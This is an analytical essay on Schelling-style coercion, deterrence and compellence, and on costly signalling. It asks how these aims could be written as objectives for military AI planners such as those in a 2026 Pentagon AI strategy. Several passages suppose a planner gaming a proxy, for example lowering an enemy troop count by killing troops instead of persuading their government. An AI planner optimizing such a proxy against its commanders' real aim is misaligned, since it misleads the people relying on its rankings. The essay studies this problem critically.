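# Coercive Signaling and the Diplomacy of Violence as Objectives for AI Planners

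## What coercion is, and why military AI raises the question

Coercion is the use of threats or limited force to make an adversary choose what the coercer wants. Kidnappers, trade unions, parents and states all practise it. The modern theory of coercion by states owes most to Thomas Schelling, an American economist who published *Arms and Influence* in 1966, at the height of the debate over nuclear strategy. In the opening chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence", Schelling distinguished between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". An army can take a hill by storming it, or it can shell the defenders' capital until their government orders them to withdraw. The front line may end up in the same place either way, but the shelling works only if leaders in the capital change their minds.

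The distinction now matters to people who build software, because the US military is bringing AI systems into operational planning, and one of its projects concerns deterrence. Planning software needs a definition of success. An officer can write one for capturing a hill, and a drone can check whether it has been met. It is much less clear what the officer should write when the goal is to change the minds of foreign leaders.

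### Brute force and the power to hurt

Schelling uses the term "brute force" for seizing, holding, disarming or blocking, regardless of what the adversary decides. Coercion includes deterrence, a threat meant to keep an adversary from starting something, and compellence, a threat meant to make it do, stop or undo something. Both rest on the power to hurt, the ability to inflict pain that the adversary would make concessions to avoid.

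Brute force and the power to hurt work differently in war. A better defence makes an attack by force less effective, but two states with missiles can each wreck the other's cities, and one state's losses do not reduce the other's. Brute force achieves its purpose when an army uses it. The power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because the threat of further damage is what persuades the victim to comply, and a kidnapper who kills the hostage loses that leverage.

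States use coercion because brute force can achieve only what needs no cooperation from the other side. Schelling illustrated this with unarmed combat. A few blows will disable a man, but an officer who wants to walk him to jail uses a hold that hurts when he resists and eases when he complies, so that he walks there himself. Much of what governments want from each other also requires cooperation, since only the other government can sign the treaty or recall its army.

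For the hold to work, the man must expect pain if he resists and relief if he walks. Schelling found both halves in Herodotus, who recorded the instructions that the Persians gave their envoys to the Ionian cities. The envoys were to promise cities that submitted that no harm would come to their houses and temples, and to tell cities that refused exactly who would end up enslaved. Schelling gave no formula for this, but the reasoning fits on one line. Let *h* be the harm threatened and *c* the cost of giving way, both as the target values them. Let *p* be the chance, in the target's estimate, that the harm comes if it refuses, and *q* the chance that the harm comes even if it complies. Giving way is then the better choice when

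(*p* − *q*) × *h* > *c*

Suppose the target would lose 100 from the harm and 30 from giving way. If it puts *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.1, the left side is 70 and it should comply. If it then suspects that the coercer will probably attack anyway and raises *q* to 0.6, the left side falls to 20 and it should hold out, even though the threat is as frightening and believable as before. When *q* equals *p*, no amount of threatened harm gives the target a reason to comply. Schelling observed that certain death leaves the victim no choice to make. Later writers call *p* "credibility" and the target's confidence that *q* is low "assurance".

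Real cabinets quarrel, misread situations, and do not make calculations like this one. The inequality is still useful because it shows that all four quantities are the target's own valuations and estimates. A coercer can move bombers or make promises, but then has to wait and see whether those estimates change. Tami Davis Biddle argues in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military practitioners, that coercion, unlike brute force, leaves the outcome in the hands of the threatened party. In Biddle's example, the United States tried to coerce the North Vietnamese in the 1960s, but they ended up coercing the United States by making victory require greater sacrifices than Americans would accept.

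It also matters whose estimates they are. To Londoners during the 1940 air raids, the bombs were pure violence, something to flee from. A few casualties were not going to intimidate Churchill's government, which saw the same bombs as a drag on efficiency because they made people late for work. So an instruction to "coerce the enemy" is incomplete until it names the person or body whose decision should change.

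Professionals also get the vocabulary wrong. Biddle found that US joint doctrine used "annihilation" and "erosion" for something close to brute force and coercion, respectively, and reported that an unpublished revision applied "compellence" to what Schelling had called brute force. If an officer trained on that draft typed "compel the enemy to leave" into a planning tool built on the academic literature, the officer would mean driving the enemy out by force, but the tool would produce a plan to pressure the enemy into choosing to leave.

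### Planners, objectives and proxies

An AI planner is a system that proposes or selects courses of action based on how well it predicts they will meet a stated objective, which is the goal or score it uses to rank its options. A phone's route finder works in a similar but simpler way. It generates possible routes, predicts how long each will take, and lists the fastest first, so its objective is a short travel time. A military planner built on a language model may have no numerical score, only an instruction in English such as "secure the crossing by Thursday". That instruction is still its objective, and the system still has to rank some plans above others according to how well they meet it.

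When people can't measure what they want, they often measure a proxy, which is something related that they can measure. A school that wants educated children, for example, counts examination passes. A proxy works well enough until someone optimizes hard for it, as when teachers start drilling for the examination. An AI planner is built to optimize hard, because it searches many options for the one that scores highest. If some easy option raises the proxy without advancing the aim, the search is likely to find it.

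The first of two military objectives to compare is making a bridge unusable by Thursday. Engineers can estimate how much explosive the span can withstand, and a satellite or drone can photograph the bridge on Thursday. Cloud or a decoy may make the images unreliable, but another pass will usually show whether the bridge is usable. After fifty bridges, the planner's designers will know how accurate its predictions are.

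In the other, a government must decide to withdraw its troops from a province. That decision is hard to observe. Lorries heading for the border may be carrying a withdrawing army or a routine rotation, and a cabinet may decide to leave a week before any lorry moves, or announce a departure it does not intend to make. The designers will therefore use a proxy, most obviously the number of enemy troops still in the province. But killing those troops lowers the number just as persuading their government to recall them does. A planner that ranks its options by that count has gone from coercion back to brute force without anyone choosing it, and it might even recommend destroying the roads the troops would need to go home.

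Schelling described the same problem with a jail. If its purpose is to keep criminals off the streets, success is measured by how many people are locked up, but if its purpose is to frighten people out of crime, success is measured by how few the authorities have to lock up. Low numbers are ambiguous too, since a jail may be empty because the threat works, because the police are catching nobody, or because few people wanted to steal. Deterrence between states shows this difficulty most clearly, because it succeeds when nothing happens. The political scientist Karl Mueller, whom Biddle quotes, located deterrence "in the mind of the potential aggressor".

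### The strategy of January 2026

The question is practical because people are trying to build such systems. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) set out its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in a memorandum from the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, to senior leadership. (The Trump administration uses that name for the Department of Defense, though only Congress can change it formally.) Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single accountable leader, with monthly progress reports and a first demonstration by users within six months. Two of these projects bear directly on coercion.

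One is Agent Network, which develops AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Campaign planning is much broader, and it is where a staff would normally ask what the enemy government is supposed to do in response.

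The other is Project Grant. The memorandum describes it in a single line, which says the project will help move deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", and does not explain these terms. "Static postures" presumably means forces that sit in fixed places and deter by being there. "Dynamic pressure" suggests moves that change as the adversary reacts. Defense One (2026), a news site on military affairs, took the line to be about making posture planning more dynamic. "Interpretable results" is the most ambitious phrase, because it requires someone to be able to tell how a given piece of pressure affected the other side's intentions, which the empty jail does not show.

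Hegseth also requires the Department of War's AI office to track how fast each project deploys its tools and how long its operational cycles take. The office must also devise measures of usage and "mission impact", and later funding will depend largely on these. Speed and usage are easy to count. "Mission impact" could include a change in an adversary's decisions, but the department left it undefined. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for the match between what a system pursues and what its makers intended. If Hegseth meant it that way, the department has accepted in advance some mismatch between the two, and such a mismatch is unusually hard to notice in coercion.

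The war with Iran gave an early indication of what the department measures. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, reported that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude in that campaign, Operation Epic Fury, through the Maven Smart System, the command-and-control software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Cameron Stanley, the head of the department's AI office, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, described the gain in targeting speed as "days into seconds" on one page and as weeks to hours on the next. These figures describe what American forces did, and Stanley did not address whether the strikes changed any decision in Tehran.

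### What is public about Project Grant

The department has said very little beyond its one line, which it repeated in the press release *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) put the line on its website under the heading of intelligence. Andrew Mapes, the office's second-in-command, recited it again when he described the seven projects for Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

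The fullest account of Project Grant is two sentences in Stanley's testimony of 14 May. Stanley grouped it with another intelligence project and told the subcommittee that they break down barriers between "Title 10 and Title 50 data". Title 10 of the US Code governs the armed forces, and Title 50 covers much of the law on intelligence. Stanley also named US Indo-Pacific Command, whose area includes China and Taiwan, as a co-leader of both Project Grant and Agent Network. That command already had some experience with planning software. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) described its preparations to use AI decision aids from the Thunderforge project in an annual tabletop exercise against a simulated enemy.

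The public record has shrunk since May. On 13 November the department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order on terminology, and promised that existing programs would continue (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The website redesign that followed removed basic details of the office's current priorities (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). The site now names two officials, down from nine, who had included a deputy for intelligence.

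No launch notice, contractor or result for Project Grant appears to be public. That is weak evidence about the project, since the January memorandum refers to classified annexes and Stanley offered to brief the subcommittee in more detail, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether Project Grant includes an AI planner. What officials have disclosed better supports a modest reading, in which analysts see more quickly how an adversary responds to American moves. This reading fits the project's place among the intelligence projects and the emphasis on combining data. The phrase "dynamic pressure" could also describe a more ambitious system that proposes the next move based on the adversary's last response.

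### Drafting, ranking and deciding

The effect of a badly chosen objective depends on how the machine uses it. Some tools only draft several plans from a commander's intent and the available data, and people judge the plans. Other tools compare the options or recommend one. A system that decides would choose a course of action and start it without waiting for a person to approve it.

The Army's experimental COA-GPT (Course of Action Generative Pre-trained Transformer) drafts plans and helps staff compare them. The Army tested it at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), program manager Amar Marathe says that communicating intent clearly to machines is a major scientific hurdle. Part of the laboratory's answer is to have leaders draw on a shared map.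 This is a sensible way to point out a ridge or a river crossing, but leaders can't draw an objective such as a foreign cabinet's decision to back down.

Agent Network, whose launch the department announced on 25 June, goes somewhat further. Lisbeth Perez of MeriTalk, a technology news outlet, reported that its agents would analyze operational data and recommend courses of action under human supervision. The department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options within seconds. The announcement also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

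Leaving the final decision to a human removes only part of the problem. If the software drafts the options, the commander chooses only among the plans it produced. If it ranks them, the commander sees an order based on some objective and may have only minutes to question it. A commander who doubts a ranking of plans for a bridge can ask for the engineering, but one who doubts a ranking of threats against a government would have to ask what assumptions about that government's fears are built into the ranking, and how anyone would know if they were false. Even tools that only advise therefore already raise the question of whether an optimizing planner can pursue an aim that is reached only when an adversary changes its mind.

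## Deterrence and compellence as objectives

A planner that has to change an adversary's mind might be told to keep a neighbour's army from crossing a river, which is deterrence, or to get that army to go back once it has crossed, which is compellence. Schelling thought the two tasks different enough to need separate words. English had no matching word for "deterrence", so he coined "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*. Most later researchers studied deterrence, which was the main American concern in the Cold War. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Todd Sechser (2011) searched for security articles published between 1960 and 2006 and found 152 with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title, against four with "compellence" or "compellent".

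### What sets them apart

Schelling used an example with two cars to show that compellence, unlike deterrence, requires the coercing side to initiate the confrontation. A driver can deter others by parking across a road and waiting, because anyone who keeps going would have to cause the collision. To compel that driver to move, another driver has to drive at the parked car so fast that only the parked driver can still prevent the crash.

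For that reason, compellent punishment usually continues *until* the target acts, as Biddle also puts it, whereas deterrent punishment follows only *if* the target acts. A huge threat can deter because, if it works, nobody has to carry it out. Threatening to throw a bomb unless somebody moves is much less believable, and the damage can't be undone once the bomb has gone off. A state trying to compel another therefore needs pressure that it can start, keep up for as long as the target takes to decide, and then stop. Truman used such pressure in June 1945, when French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans. He told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The French depended on those supplies and withdrew.

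A deterrent threat needs no date. It takes effect whenever someone crosses the line, which the side making it hopes never happens. Schelling thought a compellent threat must have a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance. The deadline also has to fit the demand. In Schelling's example, it makes no sense to threaten Cuba with bombing next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month. Sechser found, however, that compellent threats rarely carry an explicit deadline, since leaders like to keep their options open.

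A compellent demand is also harder to define than a deterrent one, because "go back" doesn't specify how far, while "stop where you are" sets its own limit. Nobody could misunderstand what the Western garrison in West Berlin was there to resist. If it had marched into East Berlin to make Soviet forces give way, the march alone would not have shown how much ground they had to give up.

A coercer sometimes doesn't know which actions to demand. Schelling suspected that when the United States began bombing North Vietnam in 1965, it did not know how much control Hanoi had over the Vietcong, or which kinds of Northern help the Vietcong needed most. It may therefore have demanded a result and left Hanoi to work out how to achieve it, like a father who insists on better school grades. Father and son can then disagree about whether the son complied, since he can try hard and fail, or do well by luck.

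Every threat also needs an assurance that the target will be spared if it complies. In deterrence, the target sees that assurance kept each day it stays back and isn't attacked. But under compellence, a government told "move back a mile and I won't shoot" has to wonder whether the coercer will then demand a second mile. The coercer can promise not to, but it has little evidence to offer in advance except a long record of keeping such promises.

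Giving in to a compellent threat is more conspicuous than giving in to a deterrent one. China never had to admit that American threats kept it off Quemoy, an island near its coast that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held. Soviet leaders could hardly pretend that they had been about to remove their missiles from Cuba anyway. Schelling imagined the American base at Guantánamo losing its water. If an earthquake had dried up the supply, the Americans might have left without embarrassment, but leaving because Castro had cut it off would have been a public surrender. The pressure therefore makes compliance harder. Schelling thought this a reason to keep some demands private or a little vague, so that a government could meet them without every journalist noticing.

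### When the target gives in

These differences can all be placed in the inequality from the previous section, with the cost of giving way now written *D*, for demand, and the threatened harm *H*. As before, *p* and *q* are the target's estimates of the chance of harm after refusal and after compliance. Refusing has an expected cost of *pH* and complying one of *D* + *qH*, so the target yields when

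(*p* − *q*)*H* > *D*

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose *D* is 30, *H* is 100, *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1. The target's expected loss is 60 if it refuses and 40 if it complies, so it yields. Now suppose the coercer moves in more bombers and makes angrier speeches. The target becomes nearly sure that the threat is real, and *p* rises to 0.9. But it also begins to suspect that the coercer means to attack whether or not it complies, and *q* rises to 0.65. The expected loss is now 90 for refusing and 95 for complying, so the target refuses even though it finds the threat more believable.

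Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. The steps a coercer takes to make its threat credible tend to make its promise of restraint less credible. The coercer may be lying, but Pauly also gives reasons why targets distrust sincere coercers. A coercer may have tied several demands to one punishment, so that meeting one of them brings no relief. Allies or a legislature may be able to keep the punishment going. A concession can also reveal something that prompts new demands. In the 1990s, Iraq's leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance with weapons inspections would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In the terms used here, *q* had risen to equal *p*, so more pressure could not help.

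In an experiment reported in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked 1,028 Americans in March 2018 to advise on an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. They randomly varied which side was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept or broken an earlier island deal with Vietnam. On a five-point scale, Chinese military superiority made China's threat about 0.4 points more believable and its assurances about 0.2 points less believable. Having kept the Vietnam deal made China's assurances more believable without making its threat less believable, and it made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

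Greater power still helped China on balance in this experiment, because it raised *p* by more than it raised *q*. But the typical respondent initially thought the threat was as likely as not to be real, so *p* had plenty of room to rise. Cebul and colleagues suggest that where a threat is already credible, extra power may do more to undermine the assurance. The escalation in the example above has that problem. The respondents were members of the public reading a short scenario, not a cabinet with its own territory at stake, so the direction of these effects is more useful than their size.

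Loss aversion changes the other side of the inequality. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses normally weigh more than gains of the same size (Zamir, 2012). Suppose they weigh twice as much. A government that would value gaining an island at 30 would then feel a loss of 60 if it surrendered one it already held. With the original *p* and *q*, the left side of the inequality is 50, which is less than 60, so a demand to surrender the island fails. A government considering seizing an island of equal worth would forgo only a gain of 30 by staying at home, so the same threat, equally believed, still stops it. The threatened harm is a loss in both cases, so *H* stays at 100.

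The doubling is an assumption, and researchers still argue about whether the effect is real. The reference entry *Loss aversion* cites a 2018 paper that questions whether it exists and a 2020 reply that it does, though its strength varies with circumstances. Loss aversion also describes individuals, while a cabinet decides by bargaining among people who may have different reference points. Using a fixed factor of two for every government would therefore be more precise than the psychology supports. But even if the factor is smaller, it would be a mistake to take *D* from a map or an economic valuation without checking who holds the territory now.

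### Writing the two objectives down

In the river example, the deterrence objective can be stated in one sentence: no unit of the neighbour's army crosses. This forbids a single act, which cameras can usually detect. The staff still has to decide how to respond if a unit crosses, but it doesn't need to set a deadline or a scale for partial success. Deterrence also requires some assurance that the neighbour won't be attacked if its army doesn't cross. If the neighbour thinks an attack is coming anyway, it has a reason to cross first, so a planner that massed troops on the bank to make its threat more frightening could cause the crossing it was supposed to prevent.

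If the army has already crossed and must go back, the objective needs much more in it:

- **A demand.** "All combat units return to their own side of the river" is a deed that the other government can order. "End the threat to the province" is a result, and the two sides could argue about it for years.
- **A deadline.** It must leave time for the government to decide and for the units to move. The coercer doesn't have to announce it, but the planner needs one, since without a date it can count any failing plan as one that hasn't worked yet.
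- **A rule for partial compliance.** The staff must decide beforehand what half a withdrawal is worth, and whether it earns any relief.
- **A test of lasting compliance.** Units that leave on Monday can return on Friday, so someone has to say how long they must stay away and what happens if they come back.
- **A stopping rule.** This fixes when the pressure ends, who has the authority to end it, and what the coercer will not ask for afterwards.

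The rule for scoring partial compliance can easily be too strict or too lenient. If only a complete withdrawal counts, the planner has no reason to ease pressure when nine in ten units have left, and the neighbour sees that withdrawing most of its units earned it nothing. If the score rises with each departing unit, the planner may treat a token withdrawal as progress and reward it. The size of the demand is also a choice. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, describes a tension between winning the largest concession and avoiding war, because larger demands make war more likely. A planner can make this trade-off only if it is free to set the demand, and it then needs to know how much risk of war its government will accept for each extra mile it demands.

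A coercer that wants lasting compliance usually can't keep up intense pressure for the months it takes to see whether good behaviour continues. It can instead take something to use as leverage later. In an account of British air power in the empire, cited by Schelling, Lord Portal described the terms put to Arab tribesmen whose villages the air force was bombing. They had to stop their raids, pay a fine and hand over hostages, apparently in part so that the British could enforce the terms later without bombing again. Modern governments would need a less brutal substitute, such as money in escrow or sanctions that a third party can restore.

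The stopping rule is the hardest part to reconcile with optimization. Once the neighbour has withdrawn, the planner has new evidence that this government gives way under pressure. If the planner's instructions are only to improve its own side's position, it will rank a second demand higher than before. A neighbour that understands this will expect the second demand from the start and set *q* high, which makes the first demand less likely to succeed. The rule therefore has to bind the planner after the first demand succeeds, and the neighbour needs some reason to believe that it will.

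A test of compliance that is easy to verify can make the target less willing to comply. Designers will want a test that can be checked by satellite, so that the planner can learn from the result. But newspapers can also report an act that satellites can detect, and Schelling argued that publicity makes giving in more humiliating. A planner that prefers demands with clear scores will therefore tend to prefer those that are most embarrassing to meet.

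### Is compellence harder?

Most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence, and they have offered several explanations besides loss aversion. Sechser lists Schelling's burden of the first move, Barry Posen's argument that giving in to a compellent threat invites more of them, and Robert Art's argument that compellence humiliates its target and stirs its passions. Sechser built the Militarized Compellent Threats dataset partly because there had long been no good data to test the claim.

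The dataset includes a case if one state explicitly demanded that another materially change the status quo and threatened military force if it did not. Sechser left out threats between states already at war, threats against rebels or terrorists, and demands that the target had to infer. The dataset also excludes cases where a state seized an island and then demanded that its former owner renounce it, since the owner could comply by doing nothing. It includes threats that look like bluffs in hindsight, because the target could not be sure at the time. Each target counts separately, so the Soviet threat to Britain and France over Suez in 1956 counts as two episodes.

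These rules produced 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001. The target complied in full in 87 of them (41.4 per cent). Sechser records partial compliance separately but doesn't count it as success. He also separates cases in which the challenger got what it wanted by fighting. Iraq refused the American demand to leave Kuwait in 1990 and a coalition then drove its army out, so the threat failed even though the army left. A planner that scored itself only on where the Iraqi army ended up would have recorded a success for coercion.

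For deterrence, Sechser cites Paul Huth's finding that about 59 per cent of threats made to protect another state succeed, and Vesna Danilovic's finding that 50 per cent do among great powers. Both figures are higher than the 41.4 per cent for compellent threats, as the conventional view predicts. An older comparison by Walter Petersen also found that deterrent threats succeed more often, but Petersen treated every war as a failed compellent threat. He included the surprise attack on Israel in 1973, although Egypt and Syria had made no compellent demand beforehand.

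Sechser calls the comparison tentative, partly because governments choose when to make threats, so neither set of cases is a random sample. The larger difficulty is that when deterrence succeeds, nothing happens, and that is as ambiguous as Schelling's empty jail. Lebow and Stein (1990), criticising two prominent studies, argued that it is hard to identify deterrence successes and to infer what would-be challengers had intended.

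If 59 of 100 deterrent threats appear to have worked, but 30 of those 59 targets never meant to attack, then only 70 threats had anything to deter, and 29 of them succeeded. That success rate of 41 per cent would erase deterrence's whole advantage over compellence. Nobody knows how many targets never meant to attack, and the true number could be much lower or higher than 30.

There are errors in the other direction too. Huth's figure covers threats to defend somebody else, and Schelling began his chapter by observing that nobody doubts a country will defend itself. Threats to defend one's own territory are probably the most effective of all, but many are never spoken, so they seldom appear in any count. The data therefore don't settle whether deterrence succeeds more often than compellence. The conventional view that it does is probably right for threats to defend one's own territory, but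 much less certain for the contested cases in which a government would want a planner's help.

Compellence seems harder to specify than deterrence but easier to observe. Sechser argues that a state is unlikely to demand something that the target was about to give up anyway, and knew of no such case in the dataset. So when an army withdraws after a threat, the threat is at least a plausible cause. A planner that learns from experience would get some feedback from compellence, though not much, since 210 cases in more than eighty years is very few by machine learning standards. With deterrence, it would see thousands of days without an attack, each with many possible explanations.

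41 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate for the success rate of peacetime ultimatums between states. Nuclear weapons should not raise it, since *Standoffs*, a study of more than 200 compellent threats, found that states with them were no more successful than states without them. The estimate may be too high for American threats, for which Pauly cites success rates of 18, 29 and 31 per cent from three counts that included different cases. It doesn't apply to bombing meant to end a war, because Sechser excluded threats made during wars.

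### Cases that blur the line

Washington had warned Moscow against putting missiles in Cuba, and in 1962 that deterrent threat failed. Getting the missiles out then required compellence, but Kennedy chose a blockade, which had some of the advantages of deterrence. Once the navy was in place around the island, it could wait, and Schelling noted that the Soviet government had about 48 hours to decide whether its ships would seek a collision. The blockade could not remove the missiles by itself, but it left the next move to Moscow, which could tolerate the consequences of turning its ships around. A planner that could find such arrangements would be more useful than one that only found heavier punishments.

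Getting an adversary to stop something it is already doing is another mixed case. As with compellence, the coercer often has to act first and set a deadline, but sometimes it doesn't have to specify how much the adversary must do. A demand to end spy flights covers all of them, but a demand to end support for an insurgency is much less clear, since support could include weapons, training, medical care or sympathetic radio broadcasts.

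The two sides often disagree about what the status quo is. American officials saw their threats against China in the 1950s as deterring an attack on Taiwan. Lebow and Stein, in an article that Sechser discusses, argued that the same threats looked compellent from Beijing because they forced China to accept the division of its own country. Sechser avoids the dispute by defining the status quo by who physically held what, which is sensible for a dataset but could mislead a planner. If Chinese leaders counted Taiwan as already theirs, staying away felt like a loss rather than a forgone gain, and *D* was larger than a planner would estimate from physical control alone.

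Sechser's rule also applies to a case from the Korean War. In 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Washington had already approved the crossing, but its troops had not yet gone over. Some scholars call the warning compellent because it asked the Americans to reverse a decision. Sechser leaves it out because nothing had changed on the ground. A planner whose objective is the adversary's decision would have to count the warning as compellent, and to do so it would need to know about a decision that the adversary was keeping secret.

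The United States wants both to deter a North Korean attack and to get North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. Pauly, in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, classes the second as a compellent goal, warns that compellence can undermine deterrence, and argues that military signals there should serve deterrence alone. If an AI planner had both objectives, it might send the same bombers for either one, and leaders in Pyongyang would have to guess whether refraining from attack was enough to get the bombers withdrawn.

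## How signals and commitments make a threat believable

When American bombers fly towards Korea, leaders in Pyongyang have to judge American resolve, meaning how much loss or risk the United States would accept before giving way. They can't observe resolve directly, only what American officials say and do, and those officials want to look resolute whether they are or not. To raise *p*, the target's estimated probability that harm will follow a refusal, a planner therefore needs an act that an irresolute government would not copy.

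### Why words carry little information

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gave the problem its standard form. Both sides lose something in a war, so two rational governments that could foresee the result would do better to agree to it without fighting. They may fail because each knows things the other doesn't, such as how well its army fights or how much it would suffer for a province. Ignorance alone can't explain the failure, since the governments could ask each other, but each may gain by lying.

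In Fearon's model, one state decides how much disputed territory to seize, and the other then accepts the loss or fights. Before the seizure, the defender may announce what it would fight for. The first state ignores this announcement. If fierce announcements made it seize less, every defender would make one, however little it cared about the territory, and the first state would learn nothing from them. The announcement therefore does not change the risk of war.

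Fearon found this pattern in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was sincere, but German leaders discounted it because they would have expected a bluffing Russia to say the same thing.

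Governments sometimes hide strength too. In 1904 Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of beating Russia, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan might have got a better deal by correcting them, but the Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A planner has the same difficulty whenever the best evidence for its threat is secret.

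Words alone sometimes persuade. Robert Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, discusses a private German message that Russian leaders believed, although Germany lost nothing directly by sending it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, describes another of Trager's results, on disputes over two issues at once. A government that says it cares most about one issue weakens its bargaining position on the other, and that loss makes the statement believable. In Yoder's example, the United States admitted in the 1960s that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more credible. Fearon's argument is strongest where only one issue is at stake and a government loses nothing by making a false claim.

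### Sinking costs and tying hands

A costly signal is an act that shows resolve because an irresolute actor would not find it worthwhile. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A leader can sink costs by spending money that can't be recovered, for example on a mobilization, or tie hands by arranging to suffer later if the threat is not carried out.

In a simple example, the target faces one of two governments and can't tell which. The resolved one values a disputed island at 40 and the irresolute one at 15. Either would certainly win the island by fighting, but would suffer losses worth 30. The resolved government would fight if it had to, since it would come out 10 ahead. The irresolute one would end up 15 worse off, so any threat it makes to fight is a bluff.

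Now suppose that sending the fleet costs 20, and that the target hands over the island when it sees the ships. The resolved government gains 40 from the island, for a net gain of 20, which is better than fighting. The irresolute government would gain only 15, less than the cost, so it keeps its ships at home. The target can conclude that a government that sends the fleet is resolved. Game theorists call this outcome a separating equilibrium. It depends on the cost of sending the fleet. At a cost of 10, both governments would send it and the target would learn nothing, while at 35 even the resolved government would rather fight.

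A penalty that applies only if the government retreats works differently. Suppose the president promises on television to take the island, and voters would punish a retreat, giving the government a loss of 10. The resolved government never suffers this loss, because it would fight anyway if the target refused. The irresolute government also avoids the loss if the target gives in, so it may be tempted to make the same promise. If the target refuses, the irresolute government will retreat and lose 10 rather than fight and lose 15. It should expect to lose by promising only if it thinks the chance of refusal is above 60 per cent.

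If voters would instead punish a retreat with a loss of 20, the irresolute government loses more by retreating than by fighting, so it will fight for an island it never thought worth a war. The promise has created the resolve it was meant to reveal, which helps explain Fearon's finding that leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, but run a greater risk of war.

In that 1997 model, nobody bluffs with either kind of signal. Part of the reason, Yoder explains, is that a resolved government loses nothing by tying its hands, so it should make the strongest promise available, and a half-hearted promise reveals weakness. Fearon called it a puzzle that real governments sometimes seem to bluff anyway. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers one solution. Mobilizing costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the odds of winning and so makes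 fighting more attractive. When Slantchev put both effects into one model, bluffing became possible again.

### Four kinds of cost

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. Fearon's two types differ on both counts. Sunk costs are incurred up front regardless of what the sender does next, while tied-hands costs come later and depend on it. Quek added installment costs, which the sender will incur later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs up front but can recoup by carrying out the threat.

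Building an air base for nuclear weapons in an allied country is a sunk cost, while running it is an installment cost, which Quek puts at roughly $260 million a year for a NATO nuclear base. An adversary may give the running costs less weight than the construction cost because it can't be sure that future governments will keep paying them.

Much of what governments do in a crisis carries reducible costs. A state that buys weapons now won't have to buy them once war starts, and civilians who have left a border town won't die there. Such steps reduce the sender's later spending or losses in a war, even if its chance of winning stays the same. In October 1962, Kennedy announced that the families of American personnel were leaving Guantánamo. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received that report just before he wrote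 his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement. He had also just received news of a higher American nuclear alert and a journalist's leak that an invasion was near, so nobody can say how much the hospital report influenced him.

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a piece of territory. Each person saw one kind, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

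| Kind of cost | When X pays | If X carries out the threat | Rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Already paid | Nothing back | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later | Pays nothing | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | Later | Pays anyway | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Already paid | Gets it back | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat no more believable than no cost at all. Ratings fell slightly, which fits the idea that a half-hearted signal shows weakness, though the drops could be due to chance. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at both levels. The no-cost ratings in the first column should have been the same in all four experiments, but they ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, presumably because of the wording. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between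 rows.

An earlier experiment by Quek gives the theory less support. Participants played a game for money, and those whom Quek had randomly made more resolved were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not they saw the signal, contrary to the theory.

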